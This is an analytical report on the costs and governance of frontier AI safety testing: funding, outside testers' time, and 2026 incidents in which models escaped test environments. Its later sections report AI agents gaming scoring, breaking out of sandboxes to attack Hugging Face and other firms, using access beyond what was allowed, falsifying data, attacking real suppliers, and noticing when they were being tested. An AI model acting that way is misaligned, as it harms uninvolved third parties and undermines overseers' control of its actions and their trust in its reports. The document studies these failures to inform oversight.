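British taxpayers pay for Inspect, but many of those who benefit are abroad, and some are AI companies that could easily pay for it themselves. A fault in a widely used harness can also distort many scores at once, whereas separate harnesses would probably have different faults. But thousands of people looking at the same code should find faults sooner. If a future British government stopped paying for Inspect, its users would still have the code, although someone else would need to maintain it.

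### The $59.5 billion estimate of 2002

NIST made a similar argument about ordinary software in 2002, when it published *The Economic Impacts of Inadequate Infrastructure for Software Testing*, a study it had commissioned from the research institute RTI. RTI used "infrastructure" to mean shared tools and methods, such as standard test procedures, reference data and ways to measure software quality. It estimated that inadequate infrastructure cost the American economy $59.5 billion a year, about 0.6% of gross domestic product.

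RTI could not observe an economy with good testing tools, so it surveyed software developers and users to estimate how one would differ. The survey covered financial services and the manufacture of cars and aircraft, where engineers rely on design software. Developers estimated how much labour they spent finding and repairing faults at each stage of a project, and how this would change if they found every fault in the stage where they introduced it. Users estimated what they spent on avoiding faults, for example by running duplicate systems, and on dealing with those that got through.

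RTI then scaled these costs up to the whole economy, mainly by using numbers of employees. It also made a lower estimate of the savings from improvements that were actually feasible:

| | Yearly cost of inadequate infrastructure | Feasible yearly saving |
|---|---|---|
| Car and aircraft manufacture | $1.8 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Financial services | $3.3 billion | $1.5 billion |
| All software developers | $21.2 billion | $10.6 billion |
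| All software users | $38.3 billion | $11.7 billion |
| **Whole economy** (developers and users) | **$59.5 billion** | **$22.2 billion** |

The $59.5 billion that people often quote as the cost of software bugs is only the difference between the costs in 2002 and the costs in an ideal world where developers caught every fault immediately. No testing tool can achieve that, so the $22.2 billion is a better guide to policy.

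Even that figure is uncertain. The two industries RTI studied account for $5.1 billion of the total, so more than 90% comes from extrapolation to firms it did not survey. Banks and aircraft makers use unusually complex software and may suffer unusually costly faults. The survey answers were also guesses about tools that did not exist. But the estimate does not have to be precise to justify shared testing tools. A hundredth of RTI's estimate of the feasible saving would still be $222 million a year, far more than a harness like Inspect is likely to cost.

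The study's most useful finding for AI is that developers would receive about 48% of the feasible savings and users would receive the rest. Even acting together, the country's software companies would have captured only about half the benefit, unless they could charge more for better software. A single company paying for tools that its competitors could also use would have captured far less. This is a rough empirical example of Esposito and Zhang's α, the share of a test's value that its builder can keep.

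### Access, pay and political control

Public money does not give either institute the right to see an unreleased model. AISI works through voluntary agreements with developers. Under an executive order of June 2026, the American government asks participating developers to voluntarily let it examine certain models for up to 30 days before the first outside partners get them. In September President Trump asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a separate safety pact, and the Associated Press found no explanation of how his administration would monitor it.

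The June order also makes the National Security Agency (NSA) a powerful rival to CAISI. It creates a classified test of models' hacking abilities, and the NSA's director helps set the threshold and decides which models have crossed it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outside expert is in a position to catch a mistake. It proposes that government-funded research centres such as MITRE and the Lincoln Laboratory assess the standards. These centres' agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers for income, and they already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances. The extra check would take time and money, and the agencies would still have the final say. It would make the standard more credible within government, but the public would still have to trust a secret test.

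Pay is a problem for both institutes, though not mainly because of the size of their budgets. AISI's top advertised salary is £145,000, or about $195,000 at the October 2026 exchange rate, and the main American federal pay scale ends just below $200,000. METR's best-paid employee earned about $244,000 in 2024, and leading AI companies pay senior researchers far more than that. AISI could pay 20 essential people an extra £100,000 each for £2 million, about 3% of its budget, but paying far above civil service salaries is politically difficult. Obernolte's attempt to remove the cap on technical experts in his bill addressed a similar obstacle.

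Public institutes therefore recruit people who accept lower pay for interesting or useful work, often from the companies they test. AISI's chief technology officer used to lead a team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director have worked at places including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They know how models are built and where developers might overlook a fault, but they may also have friends at their former employers or hope to return. Burns's short tenure at CAISI points to the opposite risk, that a government will treat experience in industry, or at one company, as a disqualification and lose the expertise.

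Ministers and presidents influence what their institutes study. In February 2025 the British government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in AISI's name and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. That July, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan included an instruction for CAISI to examine whether Chinese models reflected Chinese Communist Party positions. Elected governments are entitled to set such priorities, and AISI's narrower remit may have helped it keep its funding. But a change of government can redirect years of work, and a government can easily drop topics that embarrass it.

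AISI has little formal protection from its own ministry. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* describes it as a directorate of DSIT, so its staff are civil servants who answer to a minister. DSIT also wants AI companies to invest in Britain. AISI's website listed only an interim director, so leadership has been unsettled in Britain as well as in America. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes AISI as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow. If Parliament made AISI a regulator, AISI could demand access to models, but companies might share less voluntarily.

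If Obernolte's bill passes, it will protect CAISSI somewhat better, because a president will not be able to abolish the centre without Congress. The bill would do less to prevent quiet pressure on the centre's findings. A legal duty to publish them, with exceptions for dangerous details, would address that pressure more directly than a larger budget would.

### Help in kind from the companies

Governments also accept model credits from the companies they test. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats, will receive £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab is separate from AISI, but the same government controls both. The Treasury called the credits a "vote of confidence" in Britain.

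The credits probably cost the companies less than £200 million. The companies value them at the price customers pay, but their own cost is the computing and electricity needed to serve the extra requests. If that cost were 40% of the price, the full gift would cost them £80 million. It would still be worth £200 million to the lab if the lab would otherwise have bought the same amount of model use, and less if the lab used the models more because they were free.

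Credits for a biology laboratory could put indirect pressure on AISI, even though they do not pay it to reach any particular conclusion. A government that counts on £200 million from two developers has something to lose if it offends them, as a harsh evaluation of one of their models might. The lab will also train its staff and build its software around these companies' products, which makes it harder to switch. The government could reduce the risk by publishing the terms, including whether the companies can withdraw the credits early, and by keeping the officials who negotiate such gifts away from AISI's results.

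Free access for a test is easier to justify, as it is for METR. Who pays matters more when an institute wants to run a model many thousands of times, because the developer can then limit how thorough the test is by limiting the free allowance. Paying for tokens would remove this limit. AISI can probably afford to do so for most tests, but CAISI would quickly use up its budget.

### The European AI Office hires outside evaluators

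The European Union's AI Office, by contrast, buys much of the specialist help it needs for testing. The office is part of the European Commission and enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. In 2025 it invited bids for contracts worth about €9 million in total, similar to CAISI's yearly allocation. Five of the six lots covered kinds of risk: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; harmful manipulation; and wider effects on society. Contractors would model how each kind of harm could happen, develop tests for it and monitor new evidence. The sixth lot was for software to run tests on agents.

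Contracts avoid some of the problems with civil service pay. A company can charge a market price for a biologist's time, and the office does not have to keep a biologist on staff after the project ends. But much of the practical knowledge stays with the contractor, and the office still needs its own experts to write the specifications and notice when a contractor has delivered a weak test. The €9 million is split among six lots, an average of €1.5 million each. That could pay for a useful set of tests, but not for repeated human baselines on tasks that take weeks. The budget for the agent-testing lot could pay for more testing if the contractor started from Inspect instead of writing a new harness.

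The AI Act gives the office a power that AISI and CAISI lack. From August 2026, the Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it if the company's documents leave doubt about whether it is obeying the law, or if the Commission is investigating a serious risk. It can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

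An expert appointed by the Commission therefore does not need the developer's permission for that evaluation, and the developer cannot impose a veto like the one Anthropic had over a METR review. But there are few qualified evaluators. METR, for example, works for the AI Office but needs the companies' goodwill for its other investigations, so it can use the Commission's legal power in one project and still worry about losing access in the next.

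## OpenAI's safety tests and its release dates

Testers need time as well as access to study a model, and the developer usually decides how much time they get. In April 2025, days before OpenAI released its o3 model, the Financial Times reported that the company had cut its safety testing from months to days. The newspaper had spoken to eight people who were OpenAI staff or outside testers. System cards and testers' reports published since then contain enough dates to check the claim.

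### The report and OpenAI's reply

Testers had six months with GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, but only days with o3, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, which summarises the newspaper's story. Windows Central quotes an o3 tester: "We had more thorough safety testing when [the technology] was less important." The tester blamed demand for the model and called the haste "reckless". Experience with GPT-4 supports the worry, since testers found some of its concerning capabilities only after two months, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025).

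*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), an Investing.com article, mentions fewer resources as well as less time. OpenAI had earlier committed to special tests for misuse, such as help with biological weapons. These tests involve fine-tuning a model (training it further on selected examples) to find out how dangerous a determined group could make it. They need custom data and outside experts, and OpenAI had reportedly run them only on older, weaker models. Its safety report for o3-mini included a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o but none for any newer model.

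Some testers had also evaluated checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved while the developer is still changing it. A former technical employee called this bad practice.

OpenAI replied that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made testing faster. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also pointed out that no standard required fine-tuning tests. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, a spokesperson referred it to the company's newly updated Preparedness Framework, the rules OpenAI uses to decide which dangers to test for and what protection each requires.

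Comparing six months with a few days exaggerates the change, because the first figure covers a whole testing programme and the second covers only one tester's part of another. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before the launch, but did not state in its system card how long any of them had the model. At least one tester of o3, METR, worked on it for 15 days. The complaint about fine-tuning is more serious, because OpenAI did not address it in its reply. Faster automated tests of the ordinary model cannot show what it could do after further training.

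### How long outside testers have had

miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected most of the entries below with the help of an AI model and spot-checked them. The last entry comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Apollo Research, the tester in that entry, specialises in finding deception by AI models.

| Model and release | Tester | Time | Version tested |
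|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Outside red-teamers | About 2.5 months before release | Several snapshots |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | Not stated |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | An earlier checkpoint |
| o3, April 2025 | METR | 15 days | Not stated |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks | First checkpoint 4 weeks before release |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks | First checkpoint 15 days before release |
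| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days | Not stated |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days | Not stated |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | Two pre-release checkpoints |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days | A near-final version |

METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from 6 days in 2024 to three weeks for GPT-5, so testing periods did not shrink steadily after the newspaper's report. The later periods in the table are shorter, but most involve different testers doing different work. The table also leaves out tests of unpublished length. METR (2026), for example, does not give the length of its work on GPT-5.6 Sol, though METR did have the final checkpoint. The list of METR's model evaluations in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* includes no GPT-6 model.

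The European Union's code of practice describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. METR got its first checkpoint of GPT-5 20 business days before the release, and its work took about 15 of them. Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra and AISI had three with Claude Opus 4.6, less than a sixth of the recommended period. Developers may test their own models for much longer than they let outsiders test them, but the outsiders' results then deserve less weight as an independent check.

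Some testers have said that a shortage of time limited what they could conclude. AISI had limited time with GPT-6 Astra and did not complete its tests of how well people could monitor the model when it worked as an agent. It was therefore less sure how far the model's new abilities would help it evade monitoring in practice. Apollo reported that Astra rarely misbehaved, but warned that this was not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, meaning whether its behaviour matches what its developer and users intend. Apollo's reasons were that the testing period was short and that the model's written reasoning often showed it suspected it was being tested.

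Anthropic's testers have had similar trouble. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, Anthropic wrote that it had given outside testers "fairly short notice" and in effect thanked them for a "very rapid turnaround". For Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo received a first checkpoint on January 24, 2026, and a second on January 26, before the model's release on February 5. Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take a significant amount of time, and decided not to give a formal assessment. That decision was more useful to readers than reassurance based on a few hurried tests would have been.

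### Testing a version that will change

A developer can give testers more time by letting them start on an earlier checkpoint, but then the testers may miss a change made just before release. OpenAI says its checkpoints are nearly identical to the final models, which is hard for outsiders to verify. The dispute over o3's FrontierMath score showed that the public model differed from the version OpenAI had announced four months earlier, although those two versions differed more than a late checkpoint and a final model normally would.

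Late changes to a model are often repairs. AISI needed six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that external red-teaming had confirmed that the final safeguards blocked all verified high-severity jailbreaks, but AISI was unable to verify the final configuration. Transformer concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. That conclusion understates the value of the external red-teaming, though OpenAI chose the testers. Since AISI's first search had taken only six hours, even one more day with the final version would have been informative.

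A sensible compromise is to run the slow tests on an early checkpoint and repeat a quick set of tests on the final version. If the scores on the quick tests have changed, the slow results may no longer apply. This check, like OpenAI's retesting of GPT-6 Astra with old jailbreaks, is good at catching old faults that return but may miss new ones.

OpenAI also gained time with GPT-5.6 by releasing it in stages. At the US government's request, it first gave the model to a small group of trusted partners, and it planned to continue testing during this preview. A limited release exposes fewer people to any fault and still produces some income. It protects less well against dangers from the partners' own use, or from the model acting outside its instructions.

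### Which tests can be hurried

The minimum time for a test is roughly:

**time = preparation + the larger of (H ÷ m) and L + review**

H is the total machine-hours, m is the number of machines running at once, and L is the length of the longest rollout. Spending more money can increase m but does not change L.

Automated question sets can be run very quickly. If a set has 3,000 questions and a model needs a minute for each, one machine would take 50 hours and 100 machines would take half an hour. The tester can write the questions and check the answer key months before the model exists, and a program can do most of the grading.

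Testers also benefit from running short agent tasks in parallel. In its three days with GPT-6 Astra, Apollo ran one simulated research task 30,000 times. The model falsified data in 17 of the 10,000 runs with basic instructions, and in none of the 20,000 runs where the instructions explained the harm that false data would cause. At a rate of 17 in 10,000, a tester who did only 100 runs would have an 84% chance of seeing no falsification (0.9983¹⁰⁰). OpenAI is therefore partly right to defend automation, because a few days of automated testing can now reveal behaviour that a much longer manual test would probably miss.

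Long agent tasks are harder to fit into a short testing period. To find out whether GPT-6 Astra could break into well-protected software, OpenAI's experts asked it to attack a web browser without their help. It succeeded after 29 hours. The experts then found that the test version of the browser lacked some of the normal protections, so they asked the model to adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Although the model could use up to 64 helper agents (subagents) at once, the two attempts had to run one after the other and took 41 hours in total. A tester with three days could have completed both attempts but would have had little time for other tests.

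AISI's experience with the same model fits this pattern. It could not complete the tests that involved agents, but it finished four others, including one that measured how hard a mathematics problem the model could solve without writing out its reasoning.

Trials with people take even longer. The best way to learn whether a model helps beginners with dangerous laboratory work is to have them attempt comparable harmless work, some with the model and some without. The volunteers need time to do the work and the cells need time to grow, regardless of the launch date. Comparing a model with experts on written questions is easier, because a tester can measure the experts once and reuse their scores. For one set of questions about laboratory faults, OpenAI compared successive models with the results of 12 experts with PhDs.

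A developer without time for a trial can assume that its model has a dangerous capability. OpenAI treated GPT-6 Astra as having "High" biological capability, meaning that it might help a beginner create a known threat, and accepted that later laboratory studies might change this conclusion. This let OpenAI add safeguards without waiting for the studies, though the safeguards blocked some harmless requests. But OpenAI also had to decide that the model was below the next level, "Critical", at which it could help an expert create a new kind of threat. A precautionary assumption could not support that decision, which rested on four computer-based tests. The tests' thresholds were preliminary, and each was informed by internal discussion and outside expert advice.

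### Surprises take longest to explain

Evaluators can't schedule the study of a result they don't expect. For example, METR tried to estimate the length of the software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, but the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one case it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. The 71-hour estimate had a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

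METR did not regard any of these as a robust measurement. It relied partly on benchmark scores shared by OpenAI and on the long-term trend when it judged that the model was not far ahead of others. METR does not attribute the lack of a robust measurement to a lack of time. Still, to get a better one, a tester would have to read the attempts, repair the tasks and run them again, and more computing power would speed up only the reruns.

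AISI found that in simulated cybersecurity exercises, GPT-6 Astra sometimes attacked software suppliers outside the exercise, for example by inventing identities to win developers' trust. It did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. The model also often considered whether the exercise was a simulation, and sometimes noticed inaccuracies in it. The attacks would be much less alarming if the model made them only when it correctly believed that nothing was real. AISI was still running follow-up experiments on this question when OpenAI published the card.

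OpenAI also kept correcting its own work after the September 3 release. On September 9 it expanded its account of what the alignment tests could not establish. On September 22 it revised GPT-6 Astra's scores on a set of health tests because it had configured the tests wrongly. These changes suggest that the time before launch was too short for a complete check, even for a company with months of access to its own model. They do not show that the release was unsafe, and publishing corrections is good practice.

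Extra weeks of testing would not resolve every safety concern. METR worries that a future model might appear better behaved because it has learned to avoid detection during training. It argues that testing a finished model before release cannot rule this out, because an evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

### What a week's delay costs

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to a securities filing of November 2. Dividing by the quarter's 92 days gives about $185 million a day. The cost of releasing a model late is then:

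**cost of delay = daily revenue × share the model would add × days late**

If a new model would add 10% to Anthropic's revenue, each day's delay would cost the company about $18.5 million, and a week's delay about $130 million. Princeton's HAL tests cost $40,000, which is about what Anthropic would lose in three minutes of delay.

The 10% is an invented figure. The calculation also assumes that the model adds the full 10% from the first day, and that the company never recovers the lost sales, either later or through its older models. It assumes that everything else is ready, so only testing delays the release. It also counts revenue instead of profit, although serving customers requires expensive computing.

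A week's delay would cost much less under more cautious assumptions. If the model added only 2%, half of the lost sales came back later, and the company kept 40 cents of each remaining dollar after computing costs, the delay would cost about $5 million. That is still around 130 times the cost of HAL. The loss could exceed $130 million if customers moved to a competitor and stayed there.

The next table compares other testing costs with the original estimate of $18.5 million a day.

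| Expense | Amount | Delay that would cost the same |
|---|---|---|
| HAL's tests of nine models | $40,000 | 3 minutes |
| Part of the automated red-teaming of GPT-6 Astra | About $300,000 | 23 minutes |
| CAISSI's budget for a year | $10 million | 13 hours |
| Britain's extra money for AISI | $161 million | 9 days |

The second figure comes from OpenAI's system card, which lists computing equivalent to 200,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip for one measured part of the red-teaming. The $1.50 hourly price is the same assumption as before. OpenAI calls this a partial accounting because it leaves out the models that carried out the attacks. The figure also excludes salaries and payments to outside testers, so it is a poor guide to the total budget. OpenAI does not give an amount for another safety expense, the automatic monitoring of GPT-6 Astra's work for customers, which it says has a "significant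 compute cost".

OpenAI also spends heavily on ordinary research. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that in August 2026, the 10% of OpenAI's researchers who spent the most each used more than $7,000 worth of computing a day to run AI agents. At that rate, one researcher would spend as much in six days as HAL cost.

A large developer can therefore afford far more testing than an academic group, and will usually run short of time before money. If a day's delay costs $18.5 million, it makes sense to spend several million dollars on extra machines, night shifts or tests prepared in advance, as long as this saves a day. This favours testing that money can speed up. A slow trial with volunteers may cost little to run but still be the most expensive test, because it delays the release.

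The calculation also covers only the developer's side. The developer bears nearly all the losses from a delay, but other people would bear much of the harm from a dangerous release. The developer therefore has reason to stop testing earlier than the public would want, much as the builder of a benchmark has reason to spend too little on its upkeep. Customers also lose something from a delay, particularly if they want to use the new model to find faults in their software before attackers do.

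### When a rival releases first

Competition makes it harder for companies to delay a release. In City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo points out that no law requires companies to tell the public what their models can do, and says "they're all in a rush". OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, previewed GPT-5.6 in June and released GPT-6 Astra at the start of September. Testing each model for six months, one after another, would have taken a year and a half.

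The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

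There is a reasonable argument for such a rule. If criminals can already get the same help from a competitor's model, strict safeguards on OpenAI's model prevent less harm, while legitimate users still lose useful features. The rule also requires OpenAI to remain stricter than the competitor, so two companies with the same rule could not keep undercutting each other. But the least careful developer could still lower the standard for everyone else, and OpenAI itself decides whether the conditions are met. Checking how well a competitor's safeguards work also takes testing, when the company is under the most pressure to act quickly.

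The rule covers safeguards and does not directly permit shorter tests. But a company that expects its competitors to release models soon gains less from a long test, since those models may pose some of the same dangers anyway.

OpenAI has shown that it can slow down. It paused some training after its agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026, and it suspended work with Astra-based models that did not meet its new security rules until the work complied. It also made alignment tests a condition of using Astra inside the company. In September its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common, and wanted companies' safety frameworks to become mandatory, with outside enforcement. Kahn notes that this position is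 in tension with Pachocki's view that the need for AI-based defences is the strongest reason to keep training smarter models quickly.

A minimum testing period for every developer would reduce the business a company loses by delaying a release to test properly. In the example above, part of the $130 million is business that customers would take to a competitor with a newer model. If the competitor also had to spend 20 business days on testing, fewer customers would have a reason to leave. Each company would still earn its new revenue later, and a developer the rule didn't cover could release first.

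## The 2026 break-outs from test environments

Testers who want to measure how well a model can hack usually turn off the public version's safeguards, which would hide part of its ability. They then depend on the test environment to keep the model away from real systems. In 2026 several of these environments failed, and models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into companies that had no part in the tests.

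Testers contain a model mainly by isolating its simulated machines from their own network, limiting what those machines can reach on the internet, and monitoring the model so that someone can stop it.

| Case | Who built or ran the environment | What failed | Time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI | Isolation and monitoring | 8 days after the break-in |
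| Three Anthropic incidents, the earliest in April 2026 | Irregular, an outside firm, for Anthropic | Network settings and monitoring | About 3 months for the earliest |
| A fourth Anthropic incident, January 2026 | The same firm | Network settings and monitoring | About 7 months |
| Milder cases in Anthropic's October review | Anthropic | Limits on using the live web | About 2 months to detect and report one case |

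### The attack on Hugging Face

The OpenAI agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. OpenAI meant them to work separately and offline. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the failure of this isolation to a shared service that let agents install software. The agents turned the service into a message board, and flaws in it gave them a route to the internet.

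METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, covers the week of July 7 to 13. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices. About 1,200 agents used the message board that week and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to a summary by Greenblatt, who works at the research group Redwood Research. Within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task, but they judged that the scoring program might reject answers obtained that way. Their most common reason for the attack was to learn how the scoring worked so that they could get such answers accepted. OpenAI's version of the program had no check that would reject them, so the attack did not raise the agents' scores.

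OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. One of its teams noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May. On June 27 a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that the run could continue. In early July the agents' activity crashed the shared service. OpenAI took it offline on July 5, repaired it and resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7. The agents were back on the internet the next day and inside Hugging Face's systems by July 11. Hugging Face announced a break-in on July 16. On July 19 an alert about OpenAI's own network led OpenAI to investigate.

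OpenAI already had software that monitored the chain of thought in many of its training runs and most of its internal coding work, but it did not run this software on these tests. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI improved the software using what it had learned from the attack. The June alert also shows that detection is of little use if the people who respond do not recognise the danger.

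### Anthropic's open connections

After OpenAI disclosed the attack on July 21, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour and published the results in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Claude had been told that the test machines had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular they did, so the models could reach real systems without breaking through any barrier. In one incident, Claude reached a company's database containing several hundred rows of real data. In another, it published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by July 30 had not noticed anything.

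Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had checked every connection before the tests or watched the logs closely enough to spot the problem. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards.

The July search missed some records, including those of the January incident. Anthropic reported that incident in September, after widening the search to about 481 million records and finding nothing else as serious. It also withdrew part of its earlier explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to believe that everything they attacked was simulated. By September it had concluded that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and that they pursued the task recklessly. When researchers replayed parts of the Claude Mythos 5 run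 with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model mostly behaved as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Even after this revision, Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the machines had been offline as intended. But the revision makes monitoring look harder. One of Anthropic's newer monitoring systems, which reads the chain of thought after a run, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning led the system to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behaviour in tests.

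Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) covers less serious cases. For example, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic described the impact as minimal, but in July Claude sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026).

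### Did money or haste cause the failures?

No published source ties any of these failures to a budget, and the available figures suggest that monitoring the tests would have been affordable. METR estimated that its investigators used tokens worth about $400,000 at list prices, all supplied by OpenAI. They had about 1,300 agent records, so the cost was roughly $308 per record. At that rate, monitoring one attempt at every ExploitGym task would cost about $276,000. OpenAI used a similar amount of computing, about $300,000, for one part of its automated red-teaming of GPT-6 Astra. Routine monitoring should cost much less, because the investigators studied the same records in depth and for several purposes.

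Anthropic was also spending heavily on security before the incidents came to light. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that from April the company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and paused most new product features. The company concedes that it left evaluations out of this effort, "and third-party evaluations above all". It seems more likely that Anthropic misjudged where the danger lay than that it lacked money.

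Failure to check whether test tasks could be solved may have contributed to the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had not been solved by any OpenAI model before July, and some of those may have had no solution. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Experts could have checked in advance which of them were possible, at a cost of about $158,000 if each task took eight hours at $100 an hour. OpenAI has not said whether anyone considered doing so.

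The evidence for haste is stronger but still indirect. OpenAI restarted its tests two days after taking the damaged service offline, before the people leading its response understood the importance of the message board. It has not said that a deadline influenced the restart. An internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release carried out most of the attack, so launch pressure is not an obvious explanation. GPT-5.6 Sol, which did go on sale, accounted for only about 5% of the activity. OpenAI's own explanation is that its procedures for reporting a problem and deciding who can stop a run were weak.

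Anthropic has come closer to blaming the incidents on speed. By spring 2026, it was producing training environments faster than its systems could check them. Some environments rewarded cheating or set tasks that were impossible without it. In April the company froze changes to these environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of those in use. It suspects that the remaining flaws contributed to the incidents.

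To test the idea, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, that model tended to break out of its environment and attack other systems. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment shows that bad training environments can produce this behaviour, but not that they caused the real incidents. Anthropic's September assessment found no single root cause, and biased reasoning did not become more common during the training runs it examined. Speed also does not explain the open internet connection, which Anthropic attributes to the misunderstanding with Irregular.

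METR's agreement with OpenAI covered the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, but excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards and the quality of OpenAI's response. METR took no payment for the work, but OpenAI still set the limits of the investigation. The investigators could not run the main model. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 models to read the records, although GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack.

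The blogger thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that OpenAI's technical report showed "a distinct lack of self-reflection", especially about decision-making and safety culture. OpenAI admitted that early signals should have triggered a faster response and said it was reviewing its processes separately, but it has not explained why the on-call staff let the June run continue.

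California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). OpenAI describes the incident as a rare combination of events and says the agents used previously unknown software flaws, which are hard to plan for. But by OpenAI's own account, its staff had seen agents reach the internet seven weeks before the July 19 alert, which supports the state's allegation. The safeguards could have been inadequate even if OpenAI never tried to save money or time on them.

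### What the failures cost

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it planned to release. In late August its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI also shut down the research model behind the attack, moved staff to security and alignment, and brought in the security company CrowdStrike. It refers to "significant cost and delays" without giving a figure.

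Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on July 23 and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It signed an agreement giving METR at least eight weeks to investigate the four incidents, with wide access to records and staff. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has also cut live web access for its internal evaluations. *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (IANS, 2026) links the October disclosure to a White House directive telling AI companies to secure their systems. Still, neither company is stopping development, according to *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026).

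A pause can cost more than the monitoring that might have prevented it. By the cautious estimate given earlier, delaying a release by a week would cost a company of Anthropic's size about $5 million, 18 times the $276,000 calculated above for monitoring. Neither company has said how long the pauses delayed any release.

Searching old records is also expensive unless testers can narrow the search. If Anthropic's 481 million records averaged 20,000 tokens each, and an AI model could read them for $1 per million tokens, reading them all would cost about $9.6 million. Anthropic first scanned the records for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review only the 9.2 million it flagged. Under the same assumptions, that review would cost about $184,000.

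### Safer tests, realistic tests and their price

Anthropic now asks outside organisations to follow certain rules when they test its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards. The test environment should normally have no internet access, and the tester should confirm this before every evaluation. The tester should also let the model look for weaknesses in the environment under close supervision, check that every task has a solution, and tell the model plainly what it may and may not touch. During the test, a live monitor should end any run that goes outside these limits.

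OpenAI has introduced similar monitoring for its own tests of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After the most severe alerts, the company expects staff to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

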